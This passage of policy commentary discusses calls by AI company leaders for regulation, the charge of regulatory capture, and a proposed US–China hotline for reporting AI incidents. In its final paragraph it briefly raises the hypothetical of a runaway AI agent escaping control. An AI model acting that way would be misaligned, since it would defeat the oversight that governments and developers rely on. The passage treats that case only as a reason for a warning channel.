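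*Top AI builders are telling us plainly* (VandeHei and Allen, 2026) reported that leaders of OpenAI and Google DeepMind also asked for strict limits at the start of December. But according to *Dario Amodei Again Urges Congress to Regulate AI* (Terry, 2026), Amodei's proposals had met "a chilly reception outside Anthropic". Sacks called the plan "regulatory capture", meaning that established companies want rules that hold back their competitors. More agreement about catastrophe wouldn't answer that charge, because a company can be right about a danger and still profit from the rules against it. Lawmakers could answer it better by exempting smaller developers and preventing the largest companies from choosing their own evaluators.

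The White House has moved to set up a hotline with China for reporting AI incidents, which Amodei welcomed. This is the most concrete international step so far, though a modest one. The two governments could warn each other about a runaway AI agent without agreeing on the odds of a catastrophe, but each would have to trust the other to answer.
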